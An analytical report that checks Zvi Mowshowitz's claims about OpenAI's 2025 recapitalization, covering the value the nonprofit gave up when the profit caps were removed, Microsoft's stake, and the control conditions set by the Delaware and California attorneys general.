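# Zvi Mowshowitz's claims about OpenAI's restructuring, checked against the October 2025 recapitalization

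## What OpenAI's nonprofit owned before October 2025 and what it received

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity, the Delaware nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Since 2019 the nonprofit has controlled a for-profit company, which raises money from investors and runs the business. On 28 October 2025 the two completed a recapitalization in which the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above certain limits and took ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit also renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation.

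In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, published on 31 October 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value and some of its power. Mowshowitz, who called himself a "rogue journalist about AI" in McKenzie's podcast interview *Bet on it*, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which he describes as free to read, with about five posts a week, mostly on AI. He had been writing about the restructuring for a year by the time it closed. Whether he was right depends first on what the nonprofit owned and controlled beforehand.

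### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI set up the for-profit company because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. OpenAI (2024) said it had raised $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take something like $10 billion. Investors would supply that much only for a return, and in an ordinary company the whole return would go to the shareholders.

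On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a profit cap. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, and this right was its residual claim.

The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so in TechCrunch's example at the time, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the profits on that stake came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. If they came to only $800 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. In general, for an investment *I*, a cap multiple *m* and total profits *X* on the stake, the investor receives the smaller of *X* and *mI*, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

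A claim like this pays the nonprofit nothing if the company does fairly well and almost everything if it does spectacularly well. OpenAI was openly aiming for the second outcome, and said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and expected multiples below 100x in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round, so the 100x figure never described Microsoft's terms. According to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. A cap growing at that rate doubles in under four years. If the reports were right, the nonprofit's residual claim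 would have shrunk in any year when profits grew more slowly than the cap, even without the recapitalization. Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to value the claim therefore has to estimate the caps.

The nonprofit's other asset was control of the for-profit company, which its board ran. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and only directors without one could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, a decision that would cut off Microsoft's access to later technology. In November 2023 the board used its control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him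 left.

Apart from these two rights, the nonprofit had very little. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 lists $14,048,303. This is the best fact on OpenAI's side, because the residual claim might one day be worth trillions, but the nonprofit could not make grants from it in the meantime.

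### From giving up control to keeping it

Investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* noted that a later round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, set a deadline at the end of 2025. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25% of the new company, a stake worth about $37.5 billion at the time.

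OpenAI published the plan on 27 December 2024. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it was proposing this because investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later pointed out that the charitable work in this plan had no explicit connection to AI safety.

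Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* used invented numbers to explain how a new company with no money of its own could buy something worth tens of billions. In its example, OpenAI is worth $30 billion while a charity controls it and $100 billion once it is an ordinary company. The new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares, which are worth $40 billion after the deal, so the nonprofit is $10 billion better off. The other owners hold the remaining 60%, worth $60 billion, and have paid no cash for it.

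Both sides gain, which is why the deal can be lawful. But the conversion in this example creates $70 billion of new value, and the nonprofit gets a seventh of it. That share is a matter for bargaining, and in OpenAI's case the directors bargaining for the charity sat on a board that had largely turned over since Altman's return. The law forbids a charity to sell its assets for less than they are worth, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could step in.

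In late January 2025 the Financial Times reported a lower figure of around $30 billion for the nonprofit's likely share, with the final amount still open. In February Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for what the nonprofit owned and promised to match any higher bid. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, started the rival company xAI and sued to stop the conversion. Altman turned the offer down the same day and jokingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that amount.

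Few people expected the $97 billion bid to succeed, but it still made the directors' position harder. Astral Codex Ten observed that a board that refused $97 billion and then took $40 billion would have to explain why. The directors could reasonably answer that a charity founded to look after AGI may care who ends up in charge of it, but that reasoning also counts against selling control to anyone. Although $40 billion would fund a lot of charitable work, the nonprofit's purpose was to see AGI built well, and it is hard to do that after selling the company that is building it.

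On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. It kept the plan to replace the capped-profit structure with one in which everyone holds normal stock. Altman wrote to employees that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. He described the switch as "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler." Axios noted that a PBC puts no limit on what an investor can make.

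In May OpenAI promised the nonprofit a large stake but gave no figure, saying only that its financial advisers would support the amount. On 11 September Taylor (2025), the board's chair, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion.

### The terms of 28 October 2025

The deal closed after the two attorneys general conditionally agreed not to oppose it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing. The nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion.

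The nonprofit's $130 billion stake was worth more than three times the $37.5 billion first reported a year earlier, mostly because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled from $150 billion. The nonprofit's percentage went from "at least 25" to 26. The main improvement was that the nonprofit kept formal control. It gave up its residual claim in return for the shares, whereas the 2024 plan would have taken both. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big win compared with the earlier plan, but he thought the earlier plan was the wrong comparison.

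The recapitalization removed the caps on investors' returns, for old investments as well as new ones. Every shareholder now has the same type of stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the value of the company. An early investor who put in $10 million is no longer limited to $1 billion. The nonprofit used to have a right to everything above the caps and nothing below them, and it now owns about a quarter of the company at any level of success. It will therefore have more than it would have had under the old terms if OpenAI is a moderately good investment, but less if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders said it might.

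A warrant, which is a right to acquire shares later at a set price, is supposed to make up for some of that. This one gives the nonprofit additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that threshold. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year, which is demanding for a company already worth $500 billion but not absurd by the standards of OpenAI's own forecasts. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but gives no formula for it, so readers of the announcement can't calculate how much of the lost upside the warrant would restore.

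OpenAI also made concessions to get Microsoft's consent. Fortune reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that reach AGI, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. An independent panel of experts must now verify any claim to have reached AGI, which the nonprofit's board could previously decide alone.

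On control, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint all of the PBC's directors and to replace them at any time.

OpenAI's case for the bargain is mostly about timing. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that its wealth will grow with the company. This is a serious point, because the nonprofit had $14 million at the start of the year. It establishes that the nonprofit received something valuable, but not whether it received enough.

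### Forecasts, arguments and hindsight

Mowshowitz wrote about the restructuring both while it was under way and after it was over. This report treats his earlier statements as forecasts and compares them with the outcome. For his later statements, it checks whether the facts are correct, the arithmetic works, and the conclusions follow.

Each statement is judged against the outcome it is about, so the relevant dates differ. Whether the nonprofit would keep control was undecided until 5 May 2025. The exact size of its stake was undecided until 28 October, but after 11 September nobody deserves credit for predicting that it would exceed $100 billion. A single post can also contain both a forecast and an argument about a finished deal. On 31 October 2025, Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had given up far too much. In the same post, he wrote that he did not expect the warrant to be honored,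 a forecast that can't be checked until 2040.

He also wrote there that he was "in no way surprised" by OpenAI going ahead. This counts as neither, because it makes no checkable claim about the deal. Evidence that he expected it would have to come from what he published beforehand.

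## How much value the nonprofit gave up

### What Mowshowitz said about the price beforehand

Mowshowitz began disputing OpenAI's valuation in September 2024, the week the press reported that it planned to become an ordinary for-profit company worth perhaps $150 billion. He wrote that $150 billion was far too low if the restructuring made OpenAI's equity genuine. Thirteen months later the company was worth $500 billion. His forecast was right, although he gave neither a figure nor a date, and part of the rise was money from new investors.

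Mowshowitz wrote about the price of buying out the nonprofit in an October 2024 post titled "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price". In February 2025 he reminded readers that he had called a buyout at about $40 billion a drastic undervaluation and potentially the largest theft in human history, so he used the phrase at least eight months before the deal was finished. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* also reported that experts feared the charity would get too little, and *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI* mentions many experts who thought the reported price was drastically low.

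Mowshowitz argued that February that Musk's $97.4 billion bid would force OpenAI to pay the nonprofit much closer to its real worth. He compared the bid to a Harberger tax, a scheme in which owners must name a price for their property and sell to anyone who offers it. OpenAI was valued at $260 billion at the time of the bid, so $40 billion was only about 15% of the company, and the nonprofit ended up with 26%. But the attorneys general and campaigners were also pressing for a larger share, and nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Musk. The rise also only brought the share back to roughly the 25% first reported in October 2024.

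In May 2025, after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* that he was very worried about the nonprofit's share of the profits. He also wrote that he did not think the nonprofit "was going to get much if any additional financial compensation" for giving up its stake. This most naturally refers to the plan OpenAI had just dropped, because it is in the past tense and appears in a list of reasons to be hopeful about the new plan. On that reading, the $130 billion doesn't make it a failed forecast.

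### A simple model of the loss

After the deal closed, Mowshowitz estimated the theft at more than $250 billion, even if the new control rights were as strong as the old ones. He thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion, but left "the full calculation to others."

Two quantities give a rough estimate of the nonprofit's loss. Let *V* be everything OpenAI will ever distribute to its owners, and let *C* be the most that investors and employees could take under the old caps. The nonprofit used to be entitled to *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. It is now entitled to 0.26*V*. When *V* is above *C*, its loss is 0.74*V* − *C*.

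For *C*, Mowshowitz used $272 billion, a figure from *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), a column by Matt Levine in Bloomberg's newsletter *Money Stuff*. Levine relied on the Wall Street Journal's account of how profits are divided. Early investors take the first $194 million. Microsoft takes 75% of the next $17.3 billion, then 49% of everything until it reaches its cap, while employees get 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%. Above the cap, all the profits go to the nonprofit. Levine didn't know the cap, so he assumed it was ten times Microsoft's investment of $13.75 billion, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would have collected $13 billion of that from the first $17.5 billion of profits. At 49%, it would need another $254 billion of profits to collect the rest, for a total of $272 billion.

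The $272 billion is the level of profits at which an assumed cap is reached. Levine said he had no idea what the real cap was. Mowshowitz thought $272 billion was low and said the calculation must also allow for equity sold since. Both adjustments reduce the estimate of the nonprofit's loss.

With *C* at $272 billion, the nonprofit gains if OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion. It loses $98 billion if OpenAI is worth $500 billion and $468 billion if OpenAI is worth $1 trillion. The loss reaches $250 billion if OpenAI is worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is worth about $1.04 trillion. Mowshowitz was thinking of reports that OpenAI wanted to go public at $1 trillion. His figures are about right at that valuation but much too high at the valuation used in the deal.

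Uncertainty about *V* makes the loss bigger, because the old claim worked like a stock option, which is worth more when the outcome is less certain. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of ending up worth nothing or $1 trillion. It is still worth $500 billion on average, and the nonprofit's 26% is worth $130 billion. The old claim would have paid $728 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or $364 billion on average. The average loss is therefore $234 billion, compared with $98 billion if OpenAI were certain to be worth $500 billion.

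The nonprofit's old claim can't have been worth more than the whole company, so if the company's average value is $500 billion, the loss can't exceed $370 billion, however widely the possible values are spread around that average. The higher of Mowshowitz's two figures is possible only if the company is worth at least $676 billion on average.

Mowshowitz first used that value because he took the $500 billion price to exclude the nonprofit's share. On that reading, the other owners' 74% was worth $500 billion, the whole company about $676 billion, and the nonprofit's 26% about $175 billion instead of $130 billion. He corrected the mistake and apologized for it, although a cross-posted copy kept the $175 billion, and even the corrected post describes the company as worth "well over $500 billion" with the nonprofit's interests included. He changed only one paragraph and left his loss figures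 as they were, but they should have changed too. With no spread in outcomes, the model gives a loss of $228 billion if the company is worth $676 billion, which is close to his lower figure, and $98 billion if it is worth $500 billion.

Mowshowitz's best argument rests on how widely OpenAI's possible profits vary. He asserted, without working it out, that most of the money OpenAI makes across possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. If he is right and the caps were fixed anywhere below $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps was worth more than half the company, and the nonprofit lost at least $120 billion at the deal's valuation. To his credit, he refused to rely on an estimate that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, which he called "deeply silly."

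Whether $40 billion was too little in 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, also depends on how widely OpenAI's possible profits were spread. If OpenAI had been certain to make exactly $157 billion, the nonprofit's claim would have been worth about $3 billion, far less than $40 billion. If it had a one in ten chance of making $1.57 trillion and otherwise made nothing, the claim was worth about $130 billion. Mowshowitz was right that $40 billion was too little if OpenAI was that kind of long shot, and its founders had always described it as one.

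### Evidence on the caps

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in spring 2026 and produced a better number than Levine's guess. GeekWire reported that in a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. A footnote added a 20% annual increase from 2025. The rate and starting year match earlier press reports about OpenAI's caps, so the $92 billion was very probably Microsoft's cap. It is about seven times the investment, which also fits Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was in "single digits now."

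Using $92 billion for Microsoft's cap in Levine's calculation lowers *C* to about $179 billion and nearly doubles the loss at $500 billion. But if the cap rose 20% a year for four years, it would reach $191 billion, *C* would rise to about $380 billion, and the loss at $500 billion would disappear. How much the nonprofit gave up therefore depends on how soon OpenAI would have made its profits, because more of them would have gone to Microsoft with each year of delay.

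The limit of 100 times did not apply to Microsoft, but it is a common mistake to think it covered investors in general. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes it that way. This mistake would reverse the verdict, because under that limit Microsoft could have taken nearly $1.4 trillion, and the nonprofit would have done very well out of the exchange even at a valuation of $1 trillion.

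### Microsoft's 27%

Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft had received shares at the nonprofit's expense. He reasoned that Microsoft used to hold 32.5%, so giving the nonprofit 26% of the company should have reduced Microsoft's stake to 74% of that, or 24%. Microsoft got 27%, a difference worth about $15 billion. He guessed that Microsoft had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit, but said he knew only what was public.

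This argument works only if the 32.5% figure excluded the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI said in its announcement that Microsoft's 27% was calculated with all owners counted, including the Foundation, and that Microsoft had held 32.5% "excluding the impact of OpenAI's recent funding rounds." By that account, new investors caused the drop. OpenAI also gave both figures on an "as-converted" basis, as if the old profit rights had already become shares, so the nonprofit would presumably have had shares too. The technology writer M.G. Siegler also read the sentence as describing dilution by new money. The wording doesn't quite rule out Mowshowitz's reading, but it is weak support for his accusation.

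The same sentence casts doubt on his larger estimates. If new investment diluted Microsoft from 32.5% to 27%, the recent investors own about 17% of OpenAI. Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that "until recently" every investor's cash flows were capped, which suggests that some of the new investors had no cap. If none of them had a cap, the nonprofit had already lost its claim to 17% of *V* before the recapitalization, and its loss from the recapitalization falls to 0.57*V* − *C*. This probably understates the loss, because some of the new investment was conditional on the restructuring.

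The table gives the loss under each assumption, with *V* known for certain. A spread of outcomes would raise the losses.

| Assumption about the old claims | Nonprofit breaks even at | Loss at $500 billion | Loss at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cap is $92 billion (*C* = $179 billion) | $242 billion | $191 billion | $561 billion |
| Levine's assumed cap (*C* = $272 billion) | $368 billion | $98 billion | $468 billion |
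| $92 billion after four yearly increases (*C* = $380 billion) | $514 billion | none (gain of $10 billion) | $360 billion |
| Levine's assumed cap, and 17% held by uncapped investors | $477 billion | $13 billion | $298 billion |

Mowshowitz's lower figure holds in every row if OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and in none if it is worth $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, gave a range of "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars," and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise one.

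The model leaves out the warrant, which would return an unknown part of the loss. But the warrant takes effect only if the share price rises tenfold, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion. At that value, the loss under Levine's caps is already above $3.4 trillion.

It also leaves out the value of control. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the original plan, with the legal expert Rose Chan Loui, opened with the difficulty of paying a charity for its advantageous position in developing AGI, which has no obvious price. The nonprofit kept formal control, so the omission matters less than it would have under that plan. But if the new rights are weaker than the old ones, the nonprofit lost more than any figure in the table.

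### The objections

OpenAI would probably have been worth less without the recapitalization, though the arithmetic so far assumes it would have been worth the same. Investors who bought at a $500 billion valuation expected normal shares, and one reader replied under Mowshowitz's post that an OpenAI unable to become a normal company would be worth less than the nonprofit's 26%. The difference needn't be that large for the nonprofit to break even. On Levine's caps and with no uncertainty, it breaks even if the unconverted company would have been worth $402 billion. If OpenAI has an even chance of failing completely, the break-even point is $266 billion. So the conversion had to raise OpenAI's value by somewhere between a quarter and nearly 90% for the nonprofit to break even, and the lower end of that range is easy to believe.

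Mowshowitz has no real answer on the size of this effect, but he disputes that the change was necessary. Some investors did demand a change, and The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI finally finalize their terms of divorce* notes that a $30 billion SoftBank investment was contingent on it. Mowshowitz accepts that future investors might need uncapped shares, but he denies that this was a reason to lift the caps on past investments, whose owners had already paid. He also argues that investors who could ask for their money back would be unlikely to do so at a $500 billion valuation, since they had bought in at under $200 billion.

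His argument about refunds holds up, because investors who took them would have given up a large profit. His complaint that past investors got hundreds of billions "in exchange for nothing" is overstated, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and its power to obstruct the conversion, as he acknowledges later in the post.

Levine had made a related point a year earlier. OpenAI could have become a for-profit company and left the old profit rights in place, but then every future buyer of shares would have had to work out what Microsoft's claim was worth. This is a good reason to turn the claims into ordinary stock, but it doesn't affect how much stock each side should get. With Levine's caps and no uncertainty, 26% was the nonprofit's fair share of a company worth $368 billion.

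At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's side argued that a smaller share of a larger company is better. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut David Schizer, Musk's witness on nonprofit governance. One of them, John Coates, said he would prefer 30% of $200 billion to a much larger share of a much smaller pie, according to TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified along the same lines, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Coates was comparing the nonprofit's position with what it would have been if OpenAI had never taken outside investment. That comparison strongly supports creating the capped-profit company in 2019, but it is a weaker defense of removing the caps in 2025, when most of the company's growth had already happened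 under them.

Altman argued that caps made sense for a single dominant AGI company but not for a field of many. Mowshowitz answered this argument in his May 2025 post, in reply to the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who had said much the same. He wrote that an oligopoly, a market with a few firms that each matter, is enough for caps to make sense. Under near-perfect competition, profits would be small anyway and the caps would do no harm. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* adds that investors who wanted the caps gone must still have expected enormous profits. The model supports this inference. If investors had thought *V* would stay below *C*, they would have been handing the nonprofit 26% of the company to remove a limit they never expected to reach. They may have paid something for simpler shares, but hardly that much.

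### Whether "theft" is the right word

Theft normally means taking something without the owner's consent, and the nonprofit consented. Its board approved the deal unanimously, and Delaware's attorney general, who had her own financial adviser, declined to object. Mowshowitz compares OpenAI to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half, but the Midas Project, in a passage he quotes twice, says the nonprofit "voluntarily transferred" the value.

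The word makes more sense if the public is the victim. A charity's directors look after its assets for a public purpose, and their consent counts for little if they are on the buyer's side. Astral Codex Ten had raised the concern that a friendly board would approve a low price. Mowshowitz considered the board "essentially captured by Altman," and its members also sat on the board of the new company. In this sense the accusation is breach of duty, which a low price alone wouldn't prove. Altman reportedly took no equity, and the gains went to Microsoft, the other investors and the employees.

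No court has ruled on whether the accusation is true. Musk told the jury that "you can't just steal a charity," according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

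Mowshowitz also made the claim without the disputed word "theft," saying that no charitable organization had ever transferred more of the public's value to private interests. This version is easier to defend, but it is true only if the loss was real, and at $500 billion that depends on profit caps that OpenAI has never published. His title says "potentially" because, he explained, one could argue that the break-up of the Soviet Union involved a larger theft.

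## What the attorneys general required and what Mowshowitz expected of them

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta could each have sued to stop the recapitalization. A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for selling its assets too cheaply, so the states do that job. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law makes its attorney general responsible for charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

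Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024. Her office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion that month from OpenAI's remark that it had heard from both offices. He also took the remark as a tacit admission that the first plan was illegal, a claim that does not appear in Jennings's account.

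### What is public about the price review

Jennings hired outside lawyers and, as her independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that such state intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. When the hiring became news in May 2025, *Delaware AG hires an investment bank to review OpenAI* (Irene, 2025) reported that the bank would examine whether the nonprofit was getting fair value.

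Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of the three aims of her review, but her announcement contains no valuation and no conclusion from Moelis. Since she didn't object, Moelis presumably did not tell her that the price was indefensible. Most of the dispute about price depends on how the residual claim is valued, and outsiders can't see how Moelis valued it.

Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is easier to inspect, because the California Department of Justice (2025) published the full memorandum of understanding (MOU), signed on 27 October 2025. It contains no valuation either. In agreeing not to object, Bonta relied on several representations by OpenAI, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz paraphrased this as a statement that the deal was fair, and added "whoops." The actual wording is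 looser, because it also covers a deal that is reasonable but not fair.

Mowshowitz wrote that he was "deeply disappointed" that both attorneys general had found the nonprofit's compensation adequate. One could naturally infer that from their decisions, but in the MOU Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him and made no such finding of his own. He reserved all his rights and could reopen the matter if OpenAI had withheld something important about the price.

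### The conditions

The two states imposed largely the same conditions, and the MOU describes them in more detail than Delaware's announcement. Mowshowitz paraphrased the MOU clause by clause in his October post. His paraphrase is mostly accurate, but some of its differences from the MOU concern how much control the nonprofit has.

Mowshowitz wrote that only the nonprofit could appoint or remove the PBC's directors. The MOU gives the nonprofit's board the "sole" power to appoint them, but omits the word "sole" when it gives the board the power to remove them. Mowshowitz also wrote that the PBC could issue Class B common stock but couldn't let its holders vote. The MOU suggests that they can. It requires the nonprofit's written approval to create shares that vote on the election of directors, except for Class B shares issued in an acquisition or similar deal, and Class B shares would need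 no exception if they carried no such vote. The MOU doesn't specify what the vote is. It may be a vote on removing directors, which would also explain the missing "sole." Even then, the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

On safety and security, the PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." In Mowshowitz's version, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also can't consider competitive pressure or market timing. The MOU contains neither phrase, and directors may still be able to consider competition where it affects the mission. OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles that the PBC must publish and follow, says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turns out. A director who believes that could argue in good faith that falling behind a less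 careful rival would harm the mission.

The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Mowshowitz described this as a power to halt releases without formal justification, which is nearly right, but nothing in the MOU excuses the committee from giving reasons. He also welcomed "the explicit granting" of the power, although the SSC already had it, according to the MOU. The attorneys general preserved the power and wrote it into an enforceable agreement. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

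The nonprofit exercises most of its other rights through its Class N common stock. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC needs its written approval to change the stated mission or the governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or amend the charter in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit would still control the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

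But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted it to. The MOU doesn't forbid this, but the nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and giving up the shares would presumably count as one. The same notice applies to a change in the PBC's mission, a material weakening of the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review the plan and charge the nonprofit for them. Three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit, but Bonta has no veto. For changes to the SSC's authority, the MOU requires only "advance notice," with no minimum period.

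At least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the PBC's board within a year. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors qualify. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each from the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

### The old control and the new

Before the deal, the nonprofit ran the for-profit company directly. In May 2025 Mowshowitz quoted Rob Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who warned that special voting shares would give the nonprofit much less power. A shareholder that elects directors doesn't manage the company day to day, and it can't decide whether to deploy a particular model. Wiblin also feared that other investors could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting their profits.

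OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta that month, confirmed part of this. Delaware law would require the directors the nonprofit chose to balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, whereas in the old company the mission came first.

| Decision | Before the recapitalization | Since the recapitalization |
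|---|---|---|
| Firing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board could do it directly | The PBC's board decides; the nonprofit can replace that board |
| Releasing a model | The nonprofit's board ran the company, and its SSC could halt a release | The PBC decides, and the SSC can still halt a release |
| Other safety and security matters | The mission came before profit | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission |
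| Ordinary business | The mission came before profit | The PBC's directors balance three interests |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The nonprofit's board decided | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval |

The attorneys general therefore addressed Wiblin's objection on safety but not on other matters. Mowshowitz thought the extra layer between the nonprofit and the business would matter most in an emergency, and he wanted the nonprofit to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly. At first the extra layer caused little delay, because almost the same people sat on both boards. The more independent the boards become, the longer it will take the nonprofit to act through the PBC.

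### What Mowshowitz expected

In May 2025 Mowshowitz said the new structure would be "not ideal but ultimately acceptable" if the nonprofit had robust control in practice, received a fair share of the profits, and spent the money on its original mission. Voting shares alone would not meet the control condition. He called them "a massive downgrade" because winning a shareholder vote would mean little while a company was deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

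The final terms gave the nonprofit special shares and kept the SSC's power over releases, the decisions Mowshowitz had worried about. On 31 October he wrote that he was "reasonably happy" with the control terms, though he still thought the deal had failed on price. He said the control terms were better than he had expected and had "real teeth," and that if they held up, they mattered more than the nonprofit's share of the profits.

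Mowshowitz had evidently been too pessimistic about control, although his May post contains no prediction precise enough to mark wrong. His change of mind makes him more credible on the price, because it shows he was willing to credit the deal where he thought it deserved it.

Mowshowitz made clearer forecasts in October. He did not expect safety to dominate OpenAI's decisions. He noted that Jennings had warned of legal action if OpenAI failed to act in the public interest, and wrote, "somehow I doubt that's going to happen."

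The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made more predictions that can be checked. He published *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* in Obsolete in May 2025 and scored them on the day the deal closed. He had predicted that the profit caps would go and that investors would not reclaim the $26.6 billion they could have asked for, and he marked both predictions as true. The first was easy to make because Altman had just announced "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock."

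Lovely marked his third prediction, that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars for the caps, as false because it got $130 billion. He judged himself too harshly, since, as he explained, the figure was higher only because OpenAI's valuation had soared. At the $300 billion valuation of spring 2025, the nonprofit's 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion. He left open his fourth prediction, that the nonprofit would spend most of the money on OpenAI's services for other charities and governments. None of the four predictions was about what the regulators would demand. In May, Lovely had doubted that a board so close to Altman would use its control. After the deal, he largely agreed with Mowshowitz that it was a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the caps.

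### Doubts about the new control

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain campaign, told Lovely that the power to hire and fire directors meant much less while the two boards were identical except for Kolter. A board is unlikely to dismiss itself. Todor Markov, another former employee, replied that the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Markov is right about the law, but his argument relies on two elected officials, rather than the board, to protect the mission, and they see OpenAI's decisions from outside and often late.

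The MOU requires a majority of the PBC's board to be independent, but this does little to reassure Hedley's side. Lovely counted eight directors. Altman is an employee, and three others, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. If those ties count against independence, only half the board was independent.

The Midas Project worried that OpenAI could treat pricing, partnerships, computing power and even the timing of releases as ordinary business rather than "safety and security" issues, so the mission-only rule would cover very little. The MOU doesn't define "safety and security."

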